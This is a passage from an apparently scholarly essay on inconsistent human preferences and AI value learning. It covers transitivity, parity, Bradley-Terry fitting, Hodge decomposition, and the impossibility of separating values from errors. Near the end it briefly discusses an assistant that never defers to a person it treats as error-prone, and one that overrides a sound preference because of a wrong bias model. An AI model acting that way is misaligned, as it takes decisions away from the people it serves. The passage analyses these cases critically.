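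Broome would reply that transitivity is part of what "better" means. Temkin accepts that people can use the word that way, but they can also use it to mean that there is most reason to rank one outcome above another. Whether those reasons always give a transitive ranking is a question about value, which we can't answer by defining a word. Temkin used to conclude that transitivity fails. He now claims only that it conflicts with the two judgments about pain, and that giving up transitivity or either judgment has implausible consequences.

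Nebel offers the strongest argument for keeping transitivity. Suppose every life in the series also contains three years of ecstasy, just enough to balance the year of agony in A. A is then neither good nor bad overall. Life D has the same three years of ecstasy but eight years of severe pain, so it is surely bad. E seems worse than D, F seems worse than E, and so on to Z. Since anything worse than something bad is itself bad, every life from D to Z must be bad. But A seems worse than Z, so A must also be bad, which contradicts the assumption that its ecstasy and agony balance.

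This contradiction arises even without transitivity. It requires only the principle that whatever is worse than a bad thing is bad, which is very hard to deny. So either one of the comparisons is wrong, or nothing is good or bad at all. Nebel tentatively blames vagueness. One more dollar never seems to make a poor person rich, yet enough dollars do. Similarly, a slight drop in intensity never seems to outweigh a doubling of duration, but the slight drops add up. Shelly Kagan, in *The Costs of Transitivity* (2015), also agrees with Temkin that the beliefs conflict, but mostly prefers to keep transitivity, except in one troubling example involving infinity.

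Nebel's argument is a good reason to think the judgments can't all be true. It doesn't settle which one to drop, and Nebel isn't certain either. It also doesn't settle whether people hold all of them, though they seem to, and with conviction.

Voorhoeve and colleagues suspect that people use the same rule of thumb in the spectrum cases as in their patient study, because neighbouring pains look similar in intensity and different in length. The structure is alike, but in the patient study the choices between neighbours were the suspicious ones, since they went against both the total benefit and the needs of the sickest. In the pain series, the choices between neighbours agree with simple addition, and the comparison between the two ends departs from it. A learner that discarded every judgment between similar options would therefore lose some that nearly everyone would defend.

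### Options that are neither better, worse nor equal

People can also seem inconsistent because they have no ranking to report. In *The possibility of parity*, Chang (2002) argues that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equally good. She calls such options "on a par". One of her examples is a choice between a career in accounting and one in skydiving.

Another is whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Suppose neither was. As with the earlier choice between two jobs, a small improvement to one wouldn't make him the more creative, so they aren't exactly equal either. Chang argues that they are still comparable. She starts with a talentless composer, who is clearly less creative than Michelangelo and so comparable with him, then imagines him improving in tiny steps until he reaches Mozart's level. If no tiny step can turn a comparable pair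 into an incomparable one, Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable too.

Someone who has to choose between options on a par may produce a cycle without making any mistake. Suppose a graduate regards careers in accounting and skydiving as on a par, even if accounting comes with a small bonus, but prefers accounting with the bonus to accounting without it. She picks accounting without the bonus over skydiving, and later picks skydiving over accounting with the bonus. If she picks at random whenever two careers are on a par, she will complete this cycle a quarter of the time. The cycle shows only that she had to choose when she had no preference.

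Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl, in *The case for comparability*, reject a fourth relation. They argue that comparative expressions in every natural language follow a rule that excludes it: if each of two things can be compared with itself in some respect, one must rank at least as high as the other in that respect. On this view the hard cases need another explanation, such as ignorance or vague language. The dispute matters more for the theory of value than for how to treat the graduate. Whether her careers are on a par, or one is better and she can't tell which, her two picks are weak evidence of a preference and no evidence of confusion.

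Nebel argues that parity does not offer a way out of the pain series, even if each life is on a par with its neighbour instead of worse. If two lives are comparable and only one of them is bad, Nebel says, the other must be better. A life on a par with a bad life is therefore bad too, so once one life in the series is bad, every life after it is also bad.

### Putting the reason into the option

Broome's way of dealing with apparent cycles is to describe the options more fully. Mamou examines it with Broome's own example of a man called Maurice. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering. But offered a choice between mountaineering and home, he goes mountaineering, because staying at home would make him feel like a coward. No such shame attaches to staying at home when the alternative is Rome. So there are really two ways of staying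 at home, and Maurice's ranking, from best to worst, is:

1. Home, when he could have gone to Rome
2. Rome
3. Mountaineering
4. Home, when he could have gone mountaineering

This ranking has no cycle and agrees with all three of his choices.

The problem with redescribing options is that it can make anyone's preferences coherent. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If we describe each option together with its alternative, that person prefers "A when B was available" to "B when A was available", and likewise for the other two pairs. There are now six options, each appearing in only one preference. Transitivity applies only when two preferences share an option, so it no longer rules anything out, and even someone who chose by tossing a coin would count as coherent.

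Broome therefore wants to limit redescription. One proposed rule, which Gustafsson applied to the dean's candidate, treats two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference. The other lets people divide outcomes as finely as they like, but requires them to be indifferent between two outcomes unless some difference justifies a preference. Under both rules, whether Maurice is coherent depends on whether it is reasonable to mind looking like a coward, which is a judgment about values. A developer who adopted either rule would have to decide which of people's concerns are reasonable before checking whether their preferences are consistent.

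James Dreier's alternative leaves the decision to Maurice. His choices are rational if he chooses mountaineering because he cares what staying at home would mean in that situation, but not if he hadn't noticed the cycle, or noticed it and didn't care about the difference. To check, Dreier would ask Maurice to imagine an impossible choice between mountaineering and staying at home without the shame. If he prefers to stay at home, the shame explains his choices.

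Mamou shows that this check can give the wrong result. Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice, but for her it is the trip to Rome that changes between choices, because she gets homesick there if she knows she could have stayed at home. She likes mountaineering more than any kind of staying at home, so she fails Dreier's check, although her choices make as much sense as his. Mamou concludes that a description should contain whatever is relevant to the person, and that decision theory can't determine what that is. This seems right, and it means that we have to find out what a person cares about before we can tell whether they are consistent.

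Asking what the person cares about also separates the cases above. The guest cares whether an apple is the last one, so the fuller description records a real difference. In the patient study, a gain of 0.05 is worth the same to a patient whichever other group the health service could have treated, and none of the participants' common explanations suggests they thought otherwise. The pain series is harder to classify. A year of agony hurts just as much whatever the alternative is, but Temkin could answer that the alternative changes how much the agony should count. Handfield argues in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity* that this need not make value intransitive. For instance, the value of a fine meal might depend on which other meals were possible, and "better than" could still be transitive.

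### Three checks

The most basic check is whether the inconsistency recurs. A careless slip usually won't, whereas the polite guest will leave the last apple every time. But biases recur too, so this check mainly catches noise. It can also mistake a reasonable choice for noise, because someone choosing between options on a par may change their answer each time without making a mistake.

A second check is whether the person can give a reason that explains the difference. The reason has to apply to one case and not the other, and it has to fit the person's other judgments. The guest's reason meets both conditions. The participant who dismissed a difference of 0.04 also gave a reason, but it would count equally against the benefit they chose to provide. People sometimes invent reasons after the fact, and sometimes have good ones they can't put into words, so this check works best alongside the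 others.

The third check is whether the person endorses the difference after seeing both cases. The guest would readily explain why one apple and two apples call for different behaviour. Tversky's students, by contrast, were almost certain that their choices had been transitive, which suggests that they wouldn't have defended their cycles. Voorhoeve and colleagues asked participants to explain individual choices but not whether they stood by the cycles, so we don't know whether participants in the patient study endorsed theirs. Landy and colleagues found that people reversed their judgment of two killings when they saw them together, so the result of this check may partly depend on showing the cases side by side.

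A learner should treat an inconsistency as part of what the person values if it passes all three checks, and as an error if it fails all three. Mixed results, as in the disease problem, are harder to interpret. In *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, Knobe (2025) describes having three intuitions about this problem at once: the sure option seems right when the question mentions lives saved, the gamble seems right when it mentions deaths, and it seems impossible that the right answer could differ, since the facts are the same. Knobe compares this to an optical illusion that persists even when the viewer knows it is an illusion.

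Someone like Knobe gives the same two conflicting answers every time, so the inconsistency passes the check for recurrence. It fails the check for endorsement, because the person knows that the facts are the same and rejects the difference between the answers. That rejection should count for more than the recurrence, which shows only that the answers aren't noise. The person also has no reason for the difference, only a separate attraction to each answer. So at least one of the answers is a mistake, but the person can't say which. Asking the same questions again would not help, and a learner that removed the framing effect would still not know whether this person wants to gamble with 600 lives.

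## What is lost when inconsistent judgments are given one score?

Most value learners remove inconsistencies without checking whether they were mistakes. They find the scores that best fit all the recorded choices and discard whatever those scores can't express.

### When one score per option is enough

The Bradley-Terry model gives each option a score, r, and predicts each choice between two options from the difference in their scores. If the model is right, r(A) − r(B) equals the log-odds for A over B, which are the natural logarithm of the share of people who chose A divided by the share who chose B. A 73 per cent majority for A, for example, gives log-odds of about 1. Naming the options in the opposite order changes the sign.

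Now go around a loop of options, from A to B to C and back to A, adding up the log-odds:

(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0

Each score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the total is zero whatever the scores are. The same is true of longer loops. If the log-odds around any loop don't add up to zero, no set of scores can reproduce them.

Conversely, if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop, one set of scores fits them all. Option A gets a score of zero, and every other option's score is the sum of the log-odds along a chain of comparisons from that option to A. Any two such chains form a loop, so they give the same score. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proves both directions for any set of options linked by comparisons, as long as people are not unanimous about any pair. Similarly, if hikers record only how far they climb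 or descend between villages, their records fit a set of altitudes exactly when the recorded changes sum to zero over every round trip.

This condition is demanding. Five options make ten pairs, each with its own log-odds, but five scores contain only four independent numbers, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the differences between them unchanged. As *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) points out, the model replaces n(n − 1)/2 numbers with n − 1 for n options. For a thousand options, it replaces 499,500 numbers with 999.

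Preferences can fail the condition for a single score even when they contain no cycle. The condition is that the log-odds of raters' choices add up to zero around any loop of options. In an example of Xing's, about 60 per cent of raters choose A over B, 60 per cent choose A over C, and 88 per cent choose B over C. The majorities rank the options A, B, C, but the log-odds from A to B to C and back to A are 0.4, 2.0 and −0.4, which add up to 2.0.

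### Separating the ranking from the rest

Log-odds that fail the condition still contain a ranking. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) extracts it with a Hodge decomposition, which splits any set of log-odds into two parts in exactly one way. The ranking part consists of differences between the options' scores, so it sums to zero around every loop. The cyclic part is the remainder, in which each option's advantages over some rivals exactly cancel its disadvantages against others.

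When raters compare every pair equally often, an option's score is the sum of its log-odds against all the others, divided by the number of options. In Xing's example, A scores (0.4 + 0.4)/3 = 0.27, B scores (−0.4 + 2.0)/3 = 0.53, and C scores −0.80.

| Pair | Observed log-odds | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.40 | −0.27 | 0.67 |
| B over C | 2.00 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| C over A | −0.40 | −1.07 | 0.67 |

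The cyclic part spreads the total of 2.0 equally over the three pairs. Summed over the pairs, the squares of the ranking part and the squares of the cyclic part add up to the squares of the observed log-odds. Here the ranking part accounts for 69 per cent of that sum of squares and the cyclic part for 31 per cent.

The scores put B first because of its lopsided win over C, although most raters prefer A to B and A also beats C. Xing interprets A as the best, in the sense that raters would say so after considering everything relevant, but thinks A's advantages are hard to spot while B's advantage over C is obvious. The Bradley-Terry model treats a 60 per cent majority as a sign that two replies are nearly equal, but it can also mean that they differ greatly in a way few raters noticed.

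People's sensitivity to differences varies a great deal, at least in simple tasks. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a given angle. The effect of the same physical difference on choices varied sixfold across participants. Rating replies is a different task, but there is no obvious reason for raters to be more uniform at it.

### What the fitted score recovers

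Developers usually adjust the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible, rather than calculating them from log-odds in this way. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that this adjustment amounts to finding the scores whose predicted choice frequencies are closest to people's actual ones. "Closest" means the smallest average Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities predicts another. The average gives more weight to pairs that appear more often in the data.

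Xing shows that this approximation is almost identical to the ranking part of the Hodge decomposition when the majorities are slim. With larger majorities, the two can differ. Okahara and colleagues warn that even a perfectly balanced set of comparisons doesn't guarantee that the fit recovers the ranking part cleanly.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that Bradley-Terry training ranks replies by their Borda count, which is how often each reply wins against a randomly drawn rival. This happens because, at the best fit, each reply's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, and a higher score always means more predicted wins. The result assumes unlimited data and a learner that can give each reply any score. Real reward models must score replies with a shared set of parameters, so they match the Borda ranking only approximately.

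The Borda count rewards answers that are acceptable against many rivals. Halpern and colleagues note the usual criticism that it can favour bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. It also depends on which answers are in the pool, and chatbots produce many near-copies of the same answer. Extra copies of an answer give comparisons with it more weight in ranking its rivals, even though nobody's opinion has changed.

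Some developers first reduce the votes on each pair to a single majority label, which looks like data cleaning but changes how the learner settles disagreements. Halpern and colleagues point out that it switches the voting rule to Copeland's, which counts how many rivals an option beats and ignores the margins.

More data doesn't remove the misfit. Pukdee and colleagues generated two sets of artificial comparisons, one from scores and one with a pattern that no scores could produce. With 128 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 6.9 percentage points for the first set and 10.2 for the second. With 131,072 comparisons, the error fell to 2.8 points for the first set but was still 6.6 for the second. The learned scores settled on the same values in both cases, so a developer who looked only at the scores would see nothing wrong.

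Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026) argue in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* that training based on the Bradley-Terry model isn't guaranteed to converge on people's actual preferences as data accumulates. Their alternative drops the Bradley-Terry formula and learns how likely a reply is to come from the preferred replies rather than the rejected ones. But it still gives each reply one number, so it can't represent a cycle either.

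### Which patients come first?

The patient study illustrates this with an actual moral choice. Voorhoeve and colleagues asked about groups A to E, each smaller and sicker than the one before, and found three cycles in the majority verdicts. The figures below are calculated from their percentages and do not appear in their paper.

The log-odds are 0.33 for A over B, 0.18 for B over C and 0.33 for C over A. They add up to 0.84 instead of zero, so no scores fit exactly. The least-squares scores, counting all ten pairs equally, are as follows.

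| Option | Patients | Score | Comparisons won, out of 316 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 12 | 0.74 | 225 |
| D | 15 | 0.27 | 182 |
| C | 19 | −0.18 | 142 |
| A | 48 | −0.40 | 122 |
| B | 27 | −0.43 | 119 |

The last column is the Borda count, which gives the same order, so ordinary Bradley-Terry training would too. The scores capture 84 per cent of the squared variation in the log-odds. The other 16 per cent is cyclic, although not all of it reflects real preferences. If a different group of 79 people had answered each question, chance would have contributed about 6 of those 16 percentage points. But the same people answered every question, so this is only a rough guide.

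The ranking fits 84 per cent of the variation but overturns two of the ten majority verdicts. It puts C above B, although 54 per cent of participants preferred B, and D above C, although 52 per cent preferred C. The ranking E, C, D, A, B overturns only the preference for B over C. All three cycles contain that preference, so reversing it breaks all of them.

The two rankings differ only in the order of C and D. In a direct choice, 41 participants preferred C and 38 preferred D. But D did better than C against every other option: it won 54 votes to C's 46 against A, 60 to 36 against B, and 30 to 19 against E. The least-squares fit includes this indirect evidence, which outweighs C's three-vote majority, so it ranks D above C. A rule that keeps as many majority verdicts as possible follows the direct vote. Copeland's rule ties C and D because each beats two rivals. Whether the 15 patients in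 D come before the 19 in C therefore depends on the repair rule, and a developer can't determine from the participants' answers which rule to use.

The order of A and B is even easier to reverse. Suppose the researchers had included another group exactly like C, and people had judged it just as they judged C. B would gain 43 votes and A only 33, putting B ahead by 162 to 155. B would also move ahead if the researchers had asked about A and B three-quarters as often as about the other pairs. In both cases the scores would contradict a third majority verdict, the 58 per cent preference for A over B.

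Training would then exaggerate the difference, as it did with the frank and tactful replies. If an AI adviser starts out equally likely to recommend C or D and the penalty strength β is 0.1, D's lead of 0.45 would make the trained adviser about 94 times as likely to recommend D as C, even though slightly more than half of the participants would have chosen C.

Whether this counts as a loss depends on whether the original choices were mistakes. Voorhoeve and colleagues distrust the choices between neighbouring groups, and both of the verdicts that the least-squares fit overturned were choices between neighbours. Ranking the groups by total benefit, or by how sick the patients are, gives E, D, C, B, A, which is almost the same as the fit's ranking. If Voorhoeve and colleagues are right, the fit corrected two errors, and the ranking that preserves more of the majority verdicts kept one of them.

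But the fit used no information about why people chose as they did, so its agreement with a theory of justice is a lucky coincidence in these data. The same numbers would have produced the same result if they had come from people with a good reason for every choice, like the polite guest who leaves the last apple.

### How cyclic are ordinary comparisons?

Xing looked for a cyclic part in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. Nobody had designed this data to produce one. After removing ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs.

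The cyclic part made up 4.2 per cent of the squared variation. To find out how much could be due to chance, Xing fitted scores to the votes, simulated new votes from those scores 2,000 times, and measured the cyclic part each time. The average was 2.5 per cent, and one simulation in twenty exceeded 3.5 per cent. So the votes very probably contain something that a single score per model can't represent.

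The effect is small. The best scores lose about 0.0034 bits of information per vote, out of a maximum of one bit. No single loop of three models was distinguishable from chance, and the evidence weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. The votes also come from many users asking about many things, so the cyclic part could arise from pooling them, even if every user were consistent.

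These results suggest that a single score is a good summary of which chatbot people prefer overall. They are less informative about individual replies, because each comparison between two models averages over many kinds of questions, and preference cycles on hard moral questions could easily be hidden in that average. A score for the whole dataset also gives routine requests the same importance as serious ones.

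### Averaging over contexts

A learner can also lose information when people's judgments are perfectly consistent within each context. In the war study, Guzmán and colleagues estimated how much weight people gave to sparing civilians in three contexts, which differed in who had chosen to take part in the war. A learner that pooled the answers without recording the context, and settled on the average weight, would lose any differences between the contexts.

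The square roots in the rightness formula correspond to an elasticity of substitution of 2, close to the researchers' estimates of 1.88 to 1.99. The elasticity measures how strongly people's answers respond to the number of soldiers that each civilian's death would save. If that number is two and the weight on civilians is α, setting the derivative of the formula to zero gives the best share of soldiers to save:

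share saved = 2(1 − α) / (2 − α)

The average of the three weights is 0.63. The table applies the formula to a war in which 6 million soldiers are at risk and killing 3 million civilians would save them all. The comparison with an averaged weight is again a new calculation that does not appear in the study.

| Context | Weight on civilians | Soldiers saved, own weight | Soldiers saved, average weight | Change in civilians killed |
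|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians supported the war | 0.49 | 68% | 54% | 420,000 fewer |
| Neither group was willing | 0.61 | 56% | 54% | 70,000 fewer |
| Soldiers volunteered | 0.80 | 33% | 54% | 610,000 more |

The averaged weight is nearly right when neither group was willing. When the soldiers had volunteered, using it would mean killing 610,000 more civilians than people's own judgments imply. When the civilians had supported the war, it would mean letting about 830,000 more soldiers die. Averaging the three answers instead of the three weights gives 52 per cent, so the problem doesn't depend on the exact method of pooling.

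This loss is avoidable even with a single score. A reward model scores a reply together with the prompt, so it can learn to score the same reply differently when the prompt mentions that the soldiers volunteered. The information is lost only if the prompt omits something that raters took into account, or if the developer merges datasets whose raters were given different information.

The learner may not be able to tell that this has happened. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that pairwise choices can't reveal the mixture of preferences in a group of differing raters. For example, suppose half the raters in one group rank three replies A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. In a second group, half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. B is everyone's second choice in the first group, but in the second, half the raters like it best and half like it least. Every pair splits evenly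 in both groups, so a learner that sees only pairs can't tell the groups apart. According to the same proof, it would need rankings of at least three replies to do so. The problem would be the same if the mixture came from one person's judgments in different contexts.

### Forced choices that look like errors

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) shows how a rational person can look careless when a rating screen has no "can't decide" button.

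In the model, a person judges options by two standards and has no fixed rate for trading one off against the other. When one option is better by both standards, she always chooses it. When the standards conflict, she has no preference but has to choose anyway. She weighs the standards on the spot, and the weights vary a little each time, so her answers to the same question vary too.

Take the woman with two job offers, and suppose the job near her parent is 5 points better for her family life and 4 points worse for her career. When forced to choose, she gives each standard a weight of about one half, with a standard deviation of 0.1. On average, the nearby job leads by 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 4 = 0.5 points. Benavoli and colleagues' formula divides this lead by the variation in the weight times the distance between +5 and −4:

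P(nearby job) ≈ Φ(0.5 / (0.1 × 9)) ≈ 0.71

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the ratio into a probability. She picks the nearby job 71 per cent of the time and the other job 29 per cent.

Now suppose she chooses between two versions of the nearby job that are identical except that one scores one point higher for family life. The average lead is again 0.5 points, but no standard favours the other version, so she chooses the better one every time. A Bradley-Terry learner would estimate an enormous difference between the versions and only a slight one between the careers. It would also treat her 29 per cent as mistakes, although she faced a real conflict each time.

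This varying noise also distorts the sums around loops, as uneven attention does in Xing's example. A learner could therefore find a cyclic part in the answers of someone whose actual preferences contain no cycle.

Mistaking a conflict for carelessness affects whether an AI will let the person decide. Benavoli and colleagues analyse a game in which an AI assistant can carry out a plan, drop it, or leave the decision to the person. If the assistant is certain what she values and treats her as error-prone, deferring to her is never its best move, because she might choose wrongly. In their 1,000 simulated cases of learning from noisy choices, an assistant that kept only its best estimate of the person's utilities never deferred to her, but assistants that also tracked their uncertainty sometimes did.

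Benavoli and colleagues' model supports the earlier warning against treating every change of answer as noise, but their conclusion that current alignment methods are "flawed from the start" because they rely on forced choices is too strong. They don't test their model of forced choice on people. The model also gives the woman an average weight, which a critic could regard as her real ranking, applied inconsistently. Their result about deference depends on the assistant ignoring its own uncertainty.

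### What a single score gains

Fitting scores loses some information about people's choices, but it also removes some of the noise if people do have a ranking and their answers vary around it at random. Every comparison that involves C or D helps to estimate the difference between them. With five options, equally frequent comparisons and independent errors of similar size, the fitted difference between two options has two-fifths of the variance of the direct comparison, which is as good as asking two and a half times as many people about that pair. If answers do vary at random around a ranking, it is sensible to put D above C in the patient study, since a majority of 41 to 38 could easily be chance.

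Scores also predict choices that nobody has made. To test this on the patient data, we can hide one pair, fit scores to the other nine, and predict the majority choice for the hidden pair. Doing this for each pair predicts the majority correctly seven times out of ten. For D and E, the scores imply that 39 per cent of people would choose D, and 38 per cent did. The three failures are A and B, B and C, and C and D, the neighbouring pairs in which a majority chose to treat more people who were less ill. People seem to have changed how they were choosing in these pairs.

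Reward models make such predictions on a much larger scale. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple ones on 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets and tested them all on replies from one of the four, UltraFeedback. The model trained on UltraFeedback predicted 82 per cent of the test comparisons correctly. Models trained on two datasets that focus on safety predicted 74 and 75 per cent, probably because those datasets contain fewer comparisons of the relevant kind. But the correct answers came from another reward model. Since that model also assigned scores, its answers contained no cycles, so the test doesn't measure how well a single score predicts the judgments of people whose preferences form cycles.

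Finally, a score gives an optimizer something to maximize. In the patient study, this hardly matters if every treatment is available, because majorities prefer E to each of the other groups. But suppose the treatment for E runs out. Majorities prefer C and D to A, A and D to B, B to C, and C to D. A rule of treating the group that no majority rejects would therefore select none of the four. D has the highest fitted score of those remaining, so an optimizer would choose it and its 15 patients would recover, although 41 of the 79 participants would have treated the 19 patients in C instead.

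## Can a learner tell a person's values from their errors?

A learner that fits one score to people's choices ignores why they made them. It would do better to work out which choices were mistakes and discount only those. But an action depends both on what someone wants and on how well they pursue it, and the learner observes only the action.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a learner cannot separate a person's values from their errors using behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward function R, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a "planner", which turns R into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and carelessness. To make the task as easy as possible, they assume the learner knows what the person would do in every situation.

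Suppose a woman smokes a cigarette every morning. At least three explanations fit.

| What she wants | How she chooses | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| To smoke (R) | Takes the action she values most | Smokes |
| Not to smoke (−R) | Takes the action she values least | Smokes |
| Nothing (every action is worth 0) | Smokes whatever her values are | Smokes |

A learner can portray anyone as perfectly rational by assigning a value of 1 to whatever they do and 0 to everything they could have done instead. It can also portray them as perfectly anti-rational by reversing those values and assuming they pursue the lowest. Any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner's choices don't depend on it. These explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation, so more observation can't rule any of them out.

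The reward functions that fit the woman's behaviour still call for very different help. An assistant should buy her cigarettes if she wants to smoke, and perhaps hide them if she doesn't. Whatever the assistant does, the outcome under at least one of these functions is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

When several theories fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation that predicts the woman's behaviour has to contain enough information to reproduce it, and the three in the table contain almost nothing else, so they are about as short as an explanation can be. A more sensible account, in which she cares about her health but gives in to cravings when she is tired, would also have to include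 how strong the cravings are and when she gives in.

Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that sensible accounts are always longer. They support this with examples such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay for something. A full account of anchoring would have to explain, for instance, why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

But the argument doesn't depend on the conjecture, because a sensible account also has a mirror image. If we reverse both the person's values and the way the planner responds to them, the behaviour stays the same and the program is barely longer. So even a learner that had found the right account couldn't use simplicity to prefer it to its exact opposite. (This assumes a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one can make any explanation short.)

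Nobody would seriously believe that the woman always does the opposite of what she wants, and we can rule out that explanation by assuming that people usually get at least some of what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann welcome assumptions like this, which they call normative, but point out that a learner can't infer them from behaviour. They think people must share many such assumptions, because people often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

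A learner will find it harder to choose between two sensible explanations. In the patient study, some participants treated the larger group when the difference in health was small and the sicker group when it was large. They may have wanted to help the sickest but overlooked small differences, or they may have believed that small differences in health shouldn't count, in which case they made no mistake. Voorhoeve and colleagues defend the first explanation, but assuming that people are mostly rational favours the second, if anything.

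### Values, attention and habit

Xing finds the same ambiguity in the comparisons that developers use to train AI systems. In Xing's model, the log-odds that raters choose one reply over another are

log-odds = default + attention × difference in value

The default is a rater's tendency to pick a reply regardless of its merits, for example because it comes first or has a familiar format. Attention is how strongly a real difference in value affects the choice. The difference in value is how much better raters would judge one reply to be than the other after considering everything relevant.

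Suppose 60 per cent of raters choose the frank reply over the tactful one, which gives log-odds of 0.4. Here are some ways to get that number:

| Default | Attention | Difference in value | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.4 | The frank reply is slightly better |
| 0 | 0.1 | 4 | The frank reply is much better, but the difference is hard to notice |
| 1.4 | 1 | −1 | The frank reply is worse, but raters favour it because it comes first |

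Xing proves that whatever values the learner assigns to the replies, some set of defaults will make them fit the data exactly. Without defaults, differences in attention can still reconcile the data with any ranking that agrees with every majority, but they can't explain a majority cycle.

Consistent data can hide the problem completely. If raters have a steady preference for concise answers, their choices may fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, with no cycles. Each score will then be the sum of a reply's value and a bonus for brevity, and the data won't show how much of the score comes from each.

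Collecting more comparisons is a slow way to make up for inattention. Suppose a learner knows that there are no defaults and wants at most a 5 per cent chance of picking the worse of two replies. If the log-odds are 0.4 in favour of the better reply, the learner needs at least 21 comparisons by Xing's formula. If raters were a tenth as attentive, it would need more than 2,000.

Response times may help. In the experiment where 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a given angle, they took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was greatest. A single choice carried almost no information about the size of the difference (0.0001 bits), while the time it took carried 0.035 bits. That is still little, but it adds up over thousands of choices, and rating platforms could easily record response times.

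However, a learner that uses response times has to assume what those times mean. With the bars, the experimenters knew the right answer and could check the assumption. When someone takes a long time over a moral question, the options may be nearly equal, or the person may be torn between two that are very different.

### Assuming a particular bias

With a few assumptions, a learner can infer a lot about a person's values. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) considers people who make yes-or-no decisions without knowing all the facts, and whose preferences are a trade-off between two kinds of mistake. For example, a doctor who treats every patient with more than a 20 per cent chance of having a disease apparently regards a missed case as four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. We could not learn this trade-off from her decisions about clear-cut cases, which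 illustrates the paper's finding that preferences are easier to identify when decisions are more uncertain.

The paper also shows that, in this setting, a learner can recover exact preferences from people who decide imperfectly. This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the setting specifies in advance what form the doctor's values take. A doctor who was trying to make mistakes could behave the same way.

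Another approach is to describe people's biases explicitly. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. If a learner treats lapses as random noise, it counts every cigarette as further evidence that this person wants to smoke.

Evans and colleagues therefore built a model of people who may have false beliefs and who give too much weight to the present. In one version, a reward d days away counts for 1/(1 + d) of its full value. Someone like this takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, since the $110 counts for only $55. But they prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because the $110 counts for $3.44 and the $100 for $3.23. On day 30, they change their mind and take the $100.

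They applied the model to people looking for somewhere to eat. Alice sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way, and goes in. If she didn't foresee the temptation, she must value the café enough to set out for it, but not enough to resist the doughnuts when she passes them. Beth has similar tastes but knows she would give in, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. A learner with no model of temptation would have to attribute Beth's detour to chance.

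In another example, someone chooses doughnuts on two occasions and the café on one. The model, which assumes that the person may give in to temptation, assigns a 59 per cent probability to their preferring the café. A version without that assumption infers from the same choices that they prefer doughnuts.

Evans and colleagues compared the model's explanations with those of human volunteers. After seeing evidence that the person preferred the café, the volunteers also explained routes like Alice's and Beth's by temptation. This agreement shows that the model's explanations resemble people's, but the experiment couldn't test whether they are correct, because the people in the examples were imaginary and had no real preferences to check.

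If the assumed bias is wrong, the learner may override a sound preference. For example, an assistant would steer someone away from doughnuts and to the café, believing this was good for them, when they simply want doughnuts more often than salad. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research showing that a learner with the wrong model of a person can make disastrous decisions with great confidence.

In the disease problem, people choose differently depending on whether they read about lives saved or deaths. Suppose a learner treats the effect of wording as a default in Xing's formula. Three assumptions about that effect fit the data exactly but lead to different conclusions about what people value. If the learner assumes that only the mention of deaths distorts people's judgment, it concludes that 72 per cent really favour the sure option. If it assumes that only the mention of lives saved does,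 the figure is 22 per cent. If it assumes that the two wordings push equally hard in opposite directions, the figure is 46 per cent, which leaves a small majority for gambling.

Assuming no particular bias, as the Bradley-Terry model does, is still an assumption about people. It implies that raters pay equal attention to every difference and have no defaults, which is probably false. Armstrong and Mindermann see promise in a method that starts by assuming a person is nearly rational and then adapts to their systematic mistakes. The developer must still make that starting assumption, but this is easier than listing every bias.

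### Armstrong's plan to combine preferences

Armstrong later proposed looking for preferences in people's thoughts instead of their behaviour, a plan he discusses in the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). The plan starts with partial preferences, which compare two imagined situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich instead of poor. An AI would find these by asking short hypothetical questions, or perhaps one day by examining the brain. It would then extend them to new situations, weight each by how strongly the person holds it, and add them up into one utility function.

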